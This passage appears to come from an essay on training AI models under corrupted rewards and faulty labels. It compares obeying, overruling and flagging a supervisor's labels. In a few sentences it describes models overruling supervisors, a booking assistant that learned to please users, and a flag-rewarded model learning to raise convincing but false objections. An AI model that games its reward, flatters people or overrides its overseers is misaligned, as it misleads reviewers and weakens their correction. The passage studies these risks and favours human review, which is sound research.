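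Rewards raise the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Its main negative result, as Armstrong and Mindermann restate it, is that if the corruption can take any form, every strategy risks losing at least half as much as the worst strategy could. For example, suppose results range from 0 to 10 under one possible true reward. A strategy that scores 5 or less loses at least half of that range. One that scores more than 5 would lose more than half if the true reward were the exact opposite, and the agent can't rule that out from the corrupted reward.

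Everitt and colleagues found that information from another source, such as a person's demonstrations, can sometimes solve the problem completely. For example, if at most one source in three is faulty and the others always report the true reward, a majority vote recovers it. Choosing at random among actions that look good enough can limit the damage in some cases, but it doesn't reveal which rewards are false.

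### Flagging a label and leaving the decision to people

A model that flags a doubtful label gets information from another source. Someone can ask the annotator whether hairline fractures were supposed to count, which no number of further labels would settle. Rechecking also corrects mistakes on both sides. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans and a model on 50, and a careful reviewer always finds the right answer:

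| | Errors are independent | Both are wrong on 40 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the supervisor's labels stand | 100 | 100 |
| Errors if the model overrules the supervisor | 50 | 50 |
| Errors if a reviewer rechecks every disagreement | 5 | 40 |
| Scans to recheck | 140 | 70 |

Flagging works better here than either obeying or overruling, but its advantage shrinks as the model and the supervisor share more mistakes. If a reviewer accepted every flag without looking, the model would be making the decision, and the number of errors would go back to 50.

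Models can already flag labels usefully. In the study by Philippov and colleagues, lexicographers replaced more than half of the dictionary-sense labels that GPT-5.5 disputed. That model was checking existing labels, though, not learning from them. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments had no way to report a label, so their results don't show whether a model in training would report one.

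*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for robots. A robot guide dog might refuse its owner's command to go when going is unsafe, but whoever gives a command should be able to override the machine's objection. This arrangement suits labels better than street crossings, because a developer can usually set a disputed label aside until someone has time to check it.

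A model rewarded whenever a reviewer accepts its flag could learn to raise objections that sound convincing, much as the booking assistant learned to please its users. Developers could instead plant wrong labels among right ones and reward the model for flagging only the wrong ones, but this would again require trusted answers.

Reviewers may also be unable to settle the question, as the lexicographers sometimes were. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a model to point out how a person's answer might be wrong, and using only the answers people still give confidently. They accept that people would often give no answer, as long as enough confident answers remain to train on.
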